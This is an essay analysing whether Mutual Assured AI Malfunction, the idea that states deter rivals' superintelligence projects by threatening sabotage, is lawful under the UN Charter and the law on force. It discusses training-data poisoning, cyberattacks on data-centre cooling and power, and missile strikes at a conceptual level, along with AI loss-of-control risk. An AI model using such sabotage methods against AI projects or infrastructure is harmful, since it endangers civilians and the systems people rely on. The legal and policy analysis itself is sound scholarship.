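# The international-law objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

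## What MAIM proposes and what the legal objection claims

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states. A state that bids for dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, or to threaten sabotage until it stops. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

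The international-law objection to MAIM starts from the UN Charter, which bans states from using or threatening force against one another. If wrecking a foreign data centre counts as force, a state that adopts MAIM bases its security on breaching the Charter and announces the breach in advance. The objection also concerns civilian infrastructure. Data centres and the power stations that supply them also serve hospitals, banks and households, so routine threats against them may make the world worse even for states with no AI projects.

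### Why states would sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that one state's superintelligence endangers every other state whether or not that state can control it. If the state keeps control, it could use the system for weapons research and pull far ahead. Hendrycks gave Kevin Frazier of the law and security site Lawfare two examples in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025): AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to locate nuclear submarines, and a breakthrough in missile defence. Either would damage a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability), which MAD depends on. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger, including its own allies.

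Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

In their account, the danger is urgent because of "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of a company with about 200 researchers that acquires 100,000 world-class artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could close it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that, on most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence would take months to years, long enough for rivals to step in. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks the whole process could take days or weeks.

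Rivals also have the means to act. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will threaten to disable any project that seems to be heading for dominance, and that a state that expects its project to be disabled has less reason to start one.

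Under MAD, a state threatens to strike back if it is attacked. MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, does not depend on retaliation, because states disrupt a project once they perceive it as an imminent threat to their survival. The sabotage would therefore often be the first hostile act between the two states, and the saboteur would have to justify it legally without pointing to an earlier attack.

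### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible hostile acts on a five-rung ladder. The first rung is espionage, by which a state learns how far a rival's AI project has come. The second is covert sabotage, which damages or slows the project while concealing who did it. The third is an overt cyberattack on the project. The fourth is a kinetic attack, such as a missile strike, that destroys the project's facilities. The fifth is broader hostilities, which extend to the rival's other assets.

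*Superintelligence Strategy* calls any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". The term is convenient for strategists but makes legal analysis harder, because it covers both tampering that goes unnoticed for months and the bombing of an occupied building.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary", and its FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether it advocates attacks. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks called kinetic strikes "pretty needless" and suggested that states place data centres away from cities, so that sabotage of an AI project would not also cut off a city's power. This restraint depends on less escalatory measures, such as cyberattacks, continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers MAIM as an alternative to an AI race, warns that if developers made their projects highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage,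 only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, also see this problem, so they want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would read as a drastic escalation.

Much of the paper is a forecast, but Hendrycks, one of its authors, also gives advice to which a legal objection could apply. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and treats it as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and so will forcibly stop their rivals. A forecast cannot break the law, even if it predicts lawbreaking. The advice, however, recommends action. Hendrycks told Frazier that it would make sense for the United States to develop cyberattacks against data centres and their power supply,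 to make the deterrent more credible. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states signal when they would threaten more severe sabotage. A government that followed this advice would be making threats from the first day, whether or not it ever carried one out.

Threats alone may be enough for MAIM to work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats MAIM as one version of a wider "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, includes the possibility that the prospect of sabotage alone leads countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI development. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the short version that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote for TIME, likewise describes the United States "threatening sabotage in the form of cyberattacks" to stop China. This version of MAIM is strategically attractive because nothing gets destroyed, but it still falls under the Charter, which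 covers threats.

### What the UN Charter forbids and allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars member states from "the threat or use of force" against one another. Customary international law, the rules that states create through consistent practice they regard as legally binding, contains the same ban. In a 2024 piece on sabotaging China's AI for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* series, the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions to the ban.

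Consent is the simplest legal basis for a foreign military operation, because a state that agrees to one on its territory suffers no breach of Article 2(4). Nobody expects a government to let others wreck its most valuable AI project, but consent could matter if MAIM developed, as its defenders hope, from unilateral threats into agreements with inspection and enforcement, since a treaty might then specify what the parties may do to a violator. Lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent to force in advance and whether it can later withdraw that consent.

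The Security Council can also authorise force under Chapter VII of the Charter. This exception is close to useless in the rivalry between the United States and China, which is MAIM's main concern, because both are permanent members and either can veto a resolution against itself. It is more useful against a project in a state that has neither a veto nor a permanent member willing to use one on its behalf.

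The remaining possible justification is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Corn and Jensen extend the right to imminent attacks. The defending state's response must also be necessary and proportionate. On the usual reading, an armed attack is graver than a use of force, so a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. MAIM faces a more basic difficulty because the rival has so far only been building an AI system.

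In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a threat to use force is unlawful if the use of that force would be unlawful. A state may therefore warn others that it will defend itself against an armed attack, but it may warn a rival that it will destroy a data centre only if destroying it would be lawful.

All these rules belong to the law on resorting to force, which lawyers call *jus ad bellum*. A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict or *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight, and it applies equally to all of them, whether or not they had a right to use force. Suppose a state bombs a rival's data centre in peacetime. The building housed military systems, the attacker struck at night when it was nearly empty, and no civilians nearby were harmed. The attacker may have followed every rule on the conduct of fighting, but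 the strike was still illegal if the attacker had no legal ground for using force. Conversely, a state with a valid claim of self-defence can commit a crime in how it fights.

Whether a data centre is a lawful target during a war is a separate question from whether a state may attack one to stop another state's research. The two are easy to confuse now because data centres have become targets in wars. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines Russian and Ukrainian attacks on them, and *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) examines attacks on Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates.

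### The objection in four premises

With these rules in place, the objection can take a more exact form:

1. Maiming attacks, or at least some of them, are uses of force under Article 2(4).
2. Threatening those attacks is unlawful as well, because Article 2(4) bans the threat of force along with its use.
3. No exception applies. The target state does not consent, the Security Council has not authorised the attack, and building AI is not an armed attack that would permit self-defence.
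4. If states come to treat such attacks as normal, the norms that protect civilian infrastructure will weaken.

Premises 1 to 3 concern legality, while premise 4 concerns consequences and does not depend on them. A lawful strike could still set a precedent that other states abuse, and an unlawful act of sabotage might set no precedent if it never became public.

The legal premises depend more closely on one another. If an act of sabotage falls short of force, threatening it is not a threat of force, and the saboteur needs no exception to Article 2(4). The argument from the ban on force then fails for that act, though other rules may still forbid it, in particular the rule against coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. A critic of MAIM therefore has to assess each rung of the escalation ladder separately, because showing that some maiming attacks are illegal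 does not show that all of them are.

The objection depends most on premise 3, because a defender of MAIM can grant that a missile strike is force and still argue that it is justified. The Charter covers attacks at some length but barely addresses preparation for them. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises international law for leaving the development of disruptive military technologies largely to defence contractors and military commands. A state racing towards superintelligence may therefore well break no rule on force, even if the race puts everyone else at risk, while a state that tries to stop it by force has to find a legal justification. MAIM's defenders will see this as a gap in the law, but the objection's supporters can argue that the law is working as intended, since it stops states from attacking one another out of fear.

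### How far the debate has taken up the law

The deterrence chapter and FAQ of *Superintelligence Strategy* do not analyse the UN Charter. Neither does the Lawfare interview, although Frazier was a fellow at a law school and Lawfare specialises in law and national security. The interview covers tort liability for AI agents, the reports that Congress might require from AI companies, and the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for mutual inspection, but not the legality of sabotaging another country's data centres.

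The best-known critics have mostly asked whether MAIM would work. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states could see each other's progress well enough. Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM unfavourably with MAD and doubt, among other things, that retaliation would be reliable and that a victim could identify its attacker. Abecassis worries about red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND stress escalation, and come nearest to the legal objection when they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". Both are established terms in the law on the use of force, but they use them without referring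 to the Charter.

The related policy literature is similar. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could lower the risk of preventive action against it by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether advanced AI will break the nuclear balance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). Such an exercise would soon raise questions under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

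As of early December 2026, searches of four prominent international-law blogs (Just Security, EJIL: Talk!, Opinio Juris and Articles of War), and more general searches that included Lawfare, found no piece that applies Article 2(4) to MAIM by name. Some pieces address related questions. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urge their profession to help regulate AI. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) discusses a rule that could also apply to foreign sabotage. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, a post on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI, which is close to the loss-of-control half of MAIM's argument.

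Most of the legal case for and against MAIM therefore has to come from similar cases. Corn and Jensen studied the closest one before the term MAIM existed. They asked whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations to corrupt China's AI training data or deny China the use of it. They think it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI could amount to an imminent armed attack, which supports premise 3. They also think that most cyber sabotage would fall below the threshold of force, so premise 1 would not apply to much of what is on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. A government that relied on their analysis could not plead self-defence, but it might not need to for a carefully limited cyber operation.

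## Which acts of sabotage count as force

The UN Charter bans force without defining it. Its drafters were thinking mainly of armies, and at the San Francisco conference of 1945 they rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban to economic pressure. Most sabotage of an AI project falls between an invasion and an embargo, so premise 1 depends on which acts courts and governments have since treated as force.

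### The scale and effects test

The leading judgment is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. Nicaragua had sued over American support for the Contra rebels. The Court held that arming and training the rebels involved the use of force, but that funding them did not, although it still broke the rule against intervention. The Court also held that an armed attack differs from lesser force in its "scale and effects".

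The Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the phrase "scale and effects" from the International Court of Justice. Lawyers convened by NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence wrote the first edition, published in 2013, and the second, Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017. The manual is not binding, but governments often cite it. Under Rule 69 of the second edition, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. The Court had used the phrase to separate armed attacks from lesser uses of force, whereas Rule 69 uses it to separate uses of force from milder acts.

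Governments have adopted this test. Australia's 2020 position, quoted in NATO CCDCOE's *Use of force*, is that states should compare a cyber activity's scale and effects with those of traditional kinetic operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) gives two examples of cyber operations that would count as force: opening a dam and causing a flood, and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control. Only the results matter in these cases, so wrecking a turbine with malware counts the same as wrecking it with a bomb.

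Lawyers disagree about whether an operation counts as force if it disables a system but leaves it physically intact. The Tallinn experts could not agree either, but they listed factors that would probably influence governments, such as how severe, immediate, direct and measurable the effects are, and whether the operation is military in character. These factors help predict how states will react, but they are not a legal definition. In 2019 France declined to rule out that an operation with no physical effects could be force, and the Netherlands took a similar view of operations with very serious economic effects. According to NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, some of the Tallinn experts would go further and treat severe but non-destructive effects on critical infrastructure as an armed attack, a graver category than force.

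This disagreement matters a great deal for MAIM because an AI project can lose months of work without any equipment breaking. No international court has ruled on such a case.

### Stuxnet and the silence of states

The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran until many of them failed, while operators saw normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted it. Shahaf, writing in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, describes the physical damage as serious and irreversible. Such damage looks like force under the scale and effects test, and the first Tallinn Manual treats Stuxnet as a clear case. But Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen report in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that no state, including Iran, has called Stuxnet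 a use of force.

A defender of MAIM can cite this silence, because state practice shapes customary law. If a state can destroy part of another's nuclear programme and nobody calls it force, the threshold for force may be higher in practice than lawyers suppose. Corn and Jensen give other examples of peacetime sabotage, including a power failure at an Iranian uranium site that they attribute to Israel and possible American interference with North Korean missiles.

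But a government may keep quiet for other reasons. It may lack proof of who attacked it, or not want to admit how badly its security failed. Other governments may want to remain free to use the same weapon. The saboteurs also stay silent, and a state that denies an operation is not claiming a right to carry it out. Delaney is correct that cyberattacks are "already normalized" in a way that missile strikes on civilian AI projects are not, but this describes politics rather than law. MAIM's defenders can cite Stuxnet as evidence that destructive sabotage can go unpunished, which is weaker than evidence that it is lawful.

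### One training run, sabotaged in three ways

In a hypothetical case, a state is three months into training a model that its rivals fear, and one of them wants to undo that progress.

The quietest method is data poisoning, which means corrupting the training data. The computers keep running, but the model learns the wrong things, and its developers may notice only when they test it. Small changes to the data can be enough. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to force. Nobody is hurt, nothing breaks, and the developer loses only time and money. A lawyer who accepts the wider view of force could argue that a sufficiently expensive failure qualifies, but would be relying on a few cautious government statements with no settled practice to support them.

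The classification could change if the developers failed to spot the corruption. According to Corn and Jensen, in the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union acquire sabotaged software that later caused a major pipeline disaster, an episode known as the Farewell Dossier, though some historians doubt the story. A poisoned model that ended up running a power grid might likewise cause physical damage long after the operation. Lawyers would then have to decide whether the saboteur must have intended or foreseen that damage for the operation to count as force, and how direct the causal link must be. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) discusses intention and causation in this area of law.

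A more aggressive saboteur might use a cyberattack to damage the data centre's cooling or power supply. If pumps burn out and chips overheat beyond repair, the attack resembles Stuxnet and is probably force. Wrecking transformers is probably force too. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*, an article on the war between the United States and Iran, notes that damaged transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace. If the power station also serves a city, the foreseeable harm to hospitals and households strengthens the case for calling the attack force. If the attack only switches the cooling off and the servers shut themselves down before overheating, the training stops but the hardware survives. Lawyers disagree about whether such a loss of function without physical damage counts as force. A brief interruption probably would not, but a shutdown lasting months might, especially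 for a government that shares the French or Dutch view.

A state that fires a missile into another state's data centre clearly uses force, and if the missile destroys the building, most lawyers would also call it an armed attack. The victim could then invoke self-defence against the attacker, even though the attacker claimed to be protecting itself.

All three methods delay the rival by the same three months. Strategists measure sabotage by the delay it causes, while the law on force gives most weight to physical damage, so a state may be able to cause much of the delay it wants without using force. This gap in premise 1 is useful to a state only if the less destructive methods work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that they will work for long. He expects cyberattacks to become harder once developers defend themselves seriously, and human sabotage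 to matter less as AI systems do and check more of the work. If he is right, a state that starts by corrupting data will be tempted to move on to methods that plainly count as force.

### Sabotage that falls short of force

When sabotage falls below the threshold of force, the main legal obstacle is the rule of non-intervention, which prohibits coercing a state on matters that it may decide for itself (its *domaine réservé*). A hostile act that coerces nobody does not break this rule.

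Corn and Jensen apply this to corrupting China's training data and conclude that whether the operation is coercive depends on its purpose. It might be if the United States intended to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Who owns the data, the state or a company, may affect whether the operation touches the *domaine réservé*, but has little bearing on coercion. In their view, no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such, and a carefully designed operation below the level of force might break no rule, although they stress that they are not advocating such an operation. Jensen sat on both Tallinn expert groups (Jensen 2017, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*), so he is an authority on the manual, but his agreement with it is not independent support.

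Their permission is an imperfect fit for MAIM because the operation they have in mind has a different aim. It slows China down, need not send China any message, and might work best if China never found out. MAIM is meant to change the rival's mind. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-risk research group, describes the regime as using the threat of sabotage "to coerce rivals" into limiting AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, want states to apply "escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort" and write that reluctant states "may still be pressured through deterrence" into cooperative arrangements. Sabotage that comes with a demand to abandon a national project is close to a textbook example of coercion.

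The other element is probably also present, because a state's choice of economic and technological policy normally belongs to its *domaine réservé* and no treaty forbids building superintelligence. MAIM's defenders could answer that a project able to endanger every country is not a purely domestic matter, but a matter usually leaves the *domaine réservé* when a state accepts international obligations about it, and serious effects abroad are not enough by themselves. A treaty limiting AI development would therefore help the defenders considerably. Private ownership of the leading American projects would also help them, though less, because a saboteur could say that it had interfered with a business and left the government free to choose its policy. That argument gets weaker once the saboteur demands that the government restrain the company.

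Even sabotage without coercion may violate the target's sovereignty, but states disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that sovereignty is only a principle from which other rules derive, and that an operation must breach one of those rules to be unlawful. France, Germany, the Netherlands and other states treat sovereignty as a rule. Corn and Robert Taylor argued for a position close to the British one in 2017. Without that position, Corn and Jensen's conclusion that some sabotage breaks no rule is much harder to defend.

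Tallinn Manual 2.0 treats sovereignty as a rule that states can violate. According to Tsvetelina van Benthem in EJIL: Talk!, the manual recognises two kinds of violation: infringing a state's territorial integrity and interfering with inherently governmental functions. Damaging cooling equipment falls under the first. Corrupting a private company's data does not clearly fit either, though the same operation against a military AI programme might interfere with a governmental function. NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* reports no agreement on the criteria or threshold for a violation when an operation causes no severe damage. Van Benthem also suggests that classifying data centres as critical infrastructure may affect how the obligation to respect sovereignty applies. She cites the United Kingdom, which has classified them this way but denies that the obligation exists.

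A state that breaks one of these rules may be excused if it is taking a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state presses a wrongdoer to comply with the law again. A countermeasure must respond to a prior breach and be proportionate. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, it also may not involve force, so it could excuse corrupting data but not a missile strike.

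The prior breach is hard to establish. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is itself "unilateral and coercive". They do not apply this argument to countermeasures, but if the race were unlawful coercion, its victims could respond with otherwise unlawful acts below the level of force. Corn and Jensen considered the same possibility for China and concluded that in most cases AI research is not a prohibited intervention. Their view is more persuasive for a project still under way, because a state makes no demand on others by training a superintelligence, even if it may one day use the finished system to coerce them. If states signed a treaty against intelligence recursion, a violation would be the prior breach that countermeasures require.

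The Commission's articles also recognise a plea of necessity, which does not require a prior breach by the other state. A state may invoke it when an unlawful act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. But the act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the plea cannot excuse aggression or other force that the Charter bans. Defenders of MAIM have not relied on necessity, though it suits their argument about loss of control better than countermeasures do. They would still have to show that the peril was imminent and that nothing milder would work.

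### When a warning becomes an unlawful threat

Premise 2 concerns the threat, the part of MAIM that defenders most want to keep. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice tied a threat's legality to that of the force threatened. It also gave an example directly relevant to MAIM: a state may not threaten force to make another state follow, or not follow, a particular political or economic path.

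Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the same principle to cyber operations. Threatening to corrupt the training run's data is therefore not a threat of force, although it may be unlawful intervention. Threatening to burn out the cooling system probably is a threat of force, and threatening a missile strike certainly is, unless the strike would be lawful self-defence.

Real warnings are seldom so specific. Hendrycks told Frazier that states will have incentives to make "a conditional threat of sabotage", and sabotage could mean any of these methods. The Court accepted that whether a signalled intention to use force amounts to a threat depends on the circumstances. A government that warned of "serious consequences" for intelligence recursion might avoid breaching the ban on threats of force because it would be unclear whether it meant force.

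MAIM's defenders, however, want governments to be clearer than that. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some ambiguity at the start, but recommend that states clarify the escalation ladder, tie threats to particular activities such as recursion, and show that they are willing to escalate further. They are right that clarity makes MAIM safer, since a rival that misreads a warning may blunder into a war. But once a state has published a ladder that includes kinetic attack, even a threat to begin with a mild cyberattack implies a threat of something worse, and the illegal threat becomes easier to prove.

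### The reply that MAIM only describes

Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that they are predicting how states will behave and do not advocate attacks. Much of their wording supports this. They write that "some leaders" may contemplate kinetic attacks, in a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong. The reader nonetheless praised the paper for including "conventional ballistic escalation as part of a sabotage strategy". Hendrycks also told Frazier, "I'm describing where the world might be at later", but he was explaining that China was not yet thinking in these terms, so the remark concerns timing more than advocacy.

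Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader, distinguishes two claims in the paper. The first is that a crude form of MAIM is the default, and the second is that states would be wise to build a better form on purpose. Delaney, also sympathetic, calls these "descriptive MAIM" and "normative MAIM" and says that the paper defends both. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of Hendrycks's organisation, is more explicit that the paper recommends MAIM. In the Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, says that the paper "is not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action" and urges policymakers to carry it out.

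The reply that MAIM is descriptive protects its proponents, whom Article 2(4) does not bind anyway, more than it protects a government that follows their advice. That government's legal risk depends on which recommendation it follows. Developing cyberattacks against data centres and power plants, as Hendrycks proposed to Frazier, is probably lawful by itself. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court found no general rule limiting a state's armaments and did not accept that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's border were an unlawful threat. Planting the malware inside a rival's power grid in advance is riskier, because the intrusion may already violate sovereignty. Lubin observes that developers of military technology build legal interpretations into it long before anyone uses it. For example, engineers who decide whether a cyber weapon pauses a cooling pump or destroys it may also be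 deciding whether its use would count as force.

Announcing that the weapon is ready for use against a rival's AI project is the step most likely to violate the ban on threats of force. Deterrence requires some version of this announcement, because a rival must know about the weapon to be deterred by it.

Defenders also argue from nuclear practice that if international law tolerates mutual assured destruction, it may seem odd to single out threats against data centres. Nuclear powers have threatened each other with annihilation for decades, and no court has stopped them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice expressly declined to pronounce on the policy of deterrence. It found, only by its President's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. It could not decide about an extreme case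 of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the threat outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The practice of nuclear deterrence suggests that a government making MAIM's threats would face few legal consequences. It is weaker evidence that the threats are lawful, because nuclear powers typically threaten to strike if someone attacks them or their allies, and force in response to an armed attack can be lawful. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to act when its rival trains a model. The comparison therefore supports the legality of MAIM's threats only if building superintelligence can itself justify force in self-defence.

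## Whether building superintelligence can justify self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that building superintelligence can justify self-defence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND charge that threats of sabotage are coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". In their view, rivals who threaten sabotage are only trying to keep some balance of power, and the threat can be a proportionate response. If this view is right, premise 3 fails, and a state might lawfully threaten even a missile strike.

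Neither "act of war" nor "balance of power" appears in the UN Charter. A state acting without the Security Council's permission may use force only against an armed attack. Lawyers often consult the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression to decide what counts as an armed attack. It lists invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. The list is not exhaustive, but everything on it involves armed force against another state. As early as 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius rejected the argument that fear of a neighbour's growing power justifies war. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore need to argue more narrowly that a state close to superintelligence is also close to attacking. They come close to this claim when they write that powerful nations will see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence".

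### How close an attack must be

On a strict reading of Article 51, a state must wait until an attack has begun before using force in self-defence. Many governments and lawyers also allow anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an attack that is about to happen. They take their standard from the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most lawyers consider preventive self-defence, which is force against a danger that may arise later, to be unlawful.

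The "last window of opportunity" test, a looser reading of imminence, would help MAIM's defenders most. The American lawyer Michael Schmitt proposed it more than twenty years ago. Under this test, a state may strike, however far off the attack is, if the attack is almost certain and the state would lose its last chance to defend itself effectively by waiting. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) quotes Schmitt's three conditions: the enemy can mount an armed attack, it has decided to do so, and the defender must act now or lose the opportunity. Schmitt wrote in 2022 that a strike is preventive and unlawful if any of these conditions is missing. He was rejecting Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine, since Ukraine had not decided to attack Russia.

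Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at the University of Sheffield, defends the looser reading in Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025). He argues that a state that waits for a nuclear strike may be unable to defend itself afterwards. He names the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia as supporters. Opinio Juris adds Israel, but contrasts these four states with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers said in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Customary law needs broad acceptance, so the critics have the stronger argument here.

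Self-defence must also be necessary, meaning that no peaceful or milder measure would work, and proportionate, meaning that it uses no more force than is needed to stop the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage proportionate to a bid for complete power. But proportionality limits an existing right of self-defence and cannot create one.

MAIM's escalation ladder fits the requirement of necessity, since states would try milder sabotage before missiles. Proportionality is harder to satisfy at the top of the ladder. Mazarr argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If so, a small strike might not remove the danger, and a campaign large enough to remove it would be hard to call proportionate.

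### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for physical attacks under MAIM, and the earliest important one went badly for the attacker.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, and that bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radioactive material. In effect, Israel argued that this was its last window of opportunity to act. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme. Iran had also attacked Osirak, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out in a defence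 of Israel's later strikes, but Iran was at war with Iraq at the time. A peacetime attack on a data centre would resemble Israel's raid more than Iran's.

Governments reacted less uniformly to the strikes on Iran in 2025. Israel began striking Iran's nuclear programme and military leadership on 13 June, and the United States attacked the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 21 June, as Articles of War's *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* (2025) recounts. Israel told the Security Council that this was its last window of opportunity. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the Israeli operation, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. MAIM's defenders can reasonably see some change since 1981,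 but a government can say that Israel may defend itself without accepting a new rule on imminence.

The legal case for the strikes on Iran also depends on facts that an AI rivalry would normally lack. Tsagourias cites attacks on Israel by Iran and its proxies, Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction, and a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency's board that Iran had breached its non-proliferation obligations. The agency's head had said in April 2025 that Iran was months from a weapon. No comparable agency inspects AI projects, and no treaty sets limits on them.

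The American justification for Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war against Iran, relies even more on past fighting. Almost two months into the war, the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, called it the latest round of an ongoing armed conflict and invoked both the defence of Israel and American self-defence (his statement is reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*). A critique on Just Security found this justification "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". Another contributor to Just Security thinks that critics of the war are too certain, because the hostilities with Iran have a different history from other recent American uses of force. If that is correct, it weakens the analogy with MAIM, because the United States and China are not in an armed conflict that either could claim to be continuing.

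### Capability without a decision to attack

The need to act now is the one of Schmitt's three conditions that an AI project comes closest to meeting. MAIM's defenders fear that a rival will become unstoppable within months of beginning intelligence recursion.

Capability is more doubtful, because an unfinished superintelligence cannot attack anyone. But Schmitt himself relaxed this condition in 2025. He wrote that Iran could meet it if it was likely to acquire a nuclear weapon in the near term, since it was working in secret, could assemble a weapon quickly and could then protect it underground. Much of that reasoning would apply to AI. Opinio Juris objects that the relaxed test has no clear limit, because "near-term" could mean a week or a year and nobody has said how likely the acquisition must be.

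The problem would be worse for AI if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no obvious threshold at which to attack. The window for acting would then close gradually, leaving no particular moment when force becomes lawful. The CNAS report on superpowers and AGI also raises a doubt about capability, since a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still have to convert it into military or economic power, and might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superhuman scientists and engineers could make that conversion very fast.

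Hendrycks and Khoja's case is weakest on the condition that the rival has decided to attack. They argue that states cannot trust a rival's promise of peaceful use. This is a good reason to be afraid, but if distrust were enough to justify self-defence, any state could attack any other that was about to gain a large military advantage. Schmitt relaxed his test for a government that had repeatedly threatened Israel, whereas a company training a model, or a government paying for one, has usually not threatened anyone.

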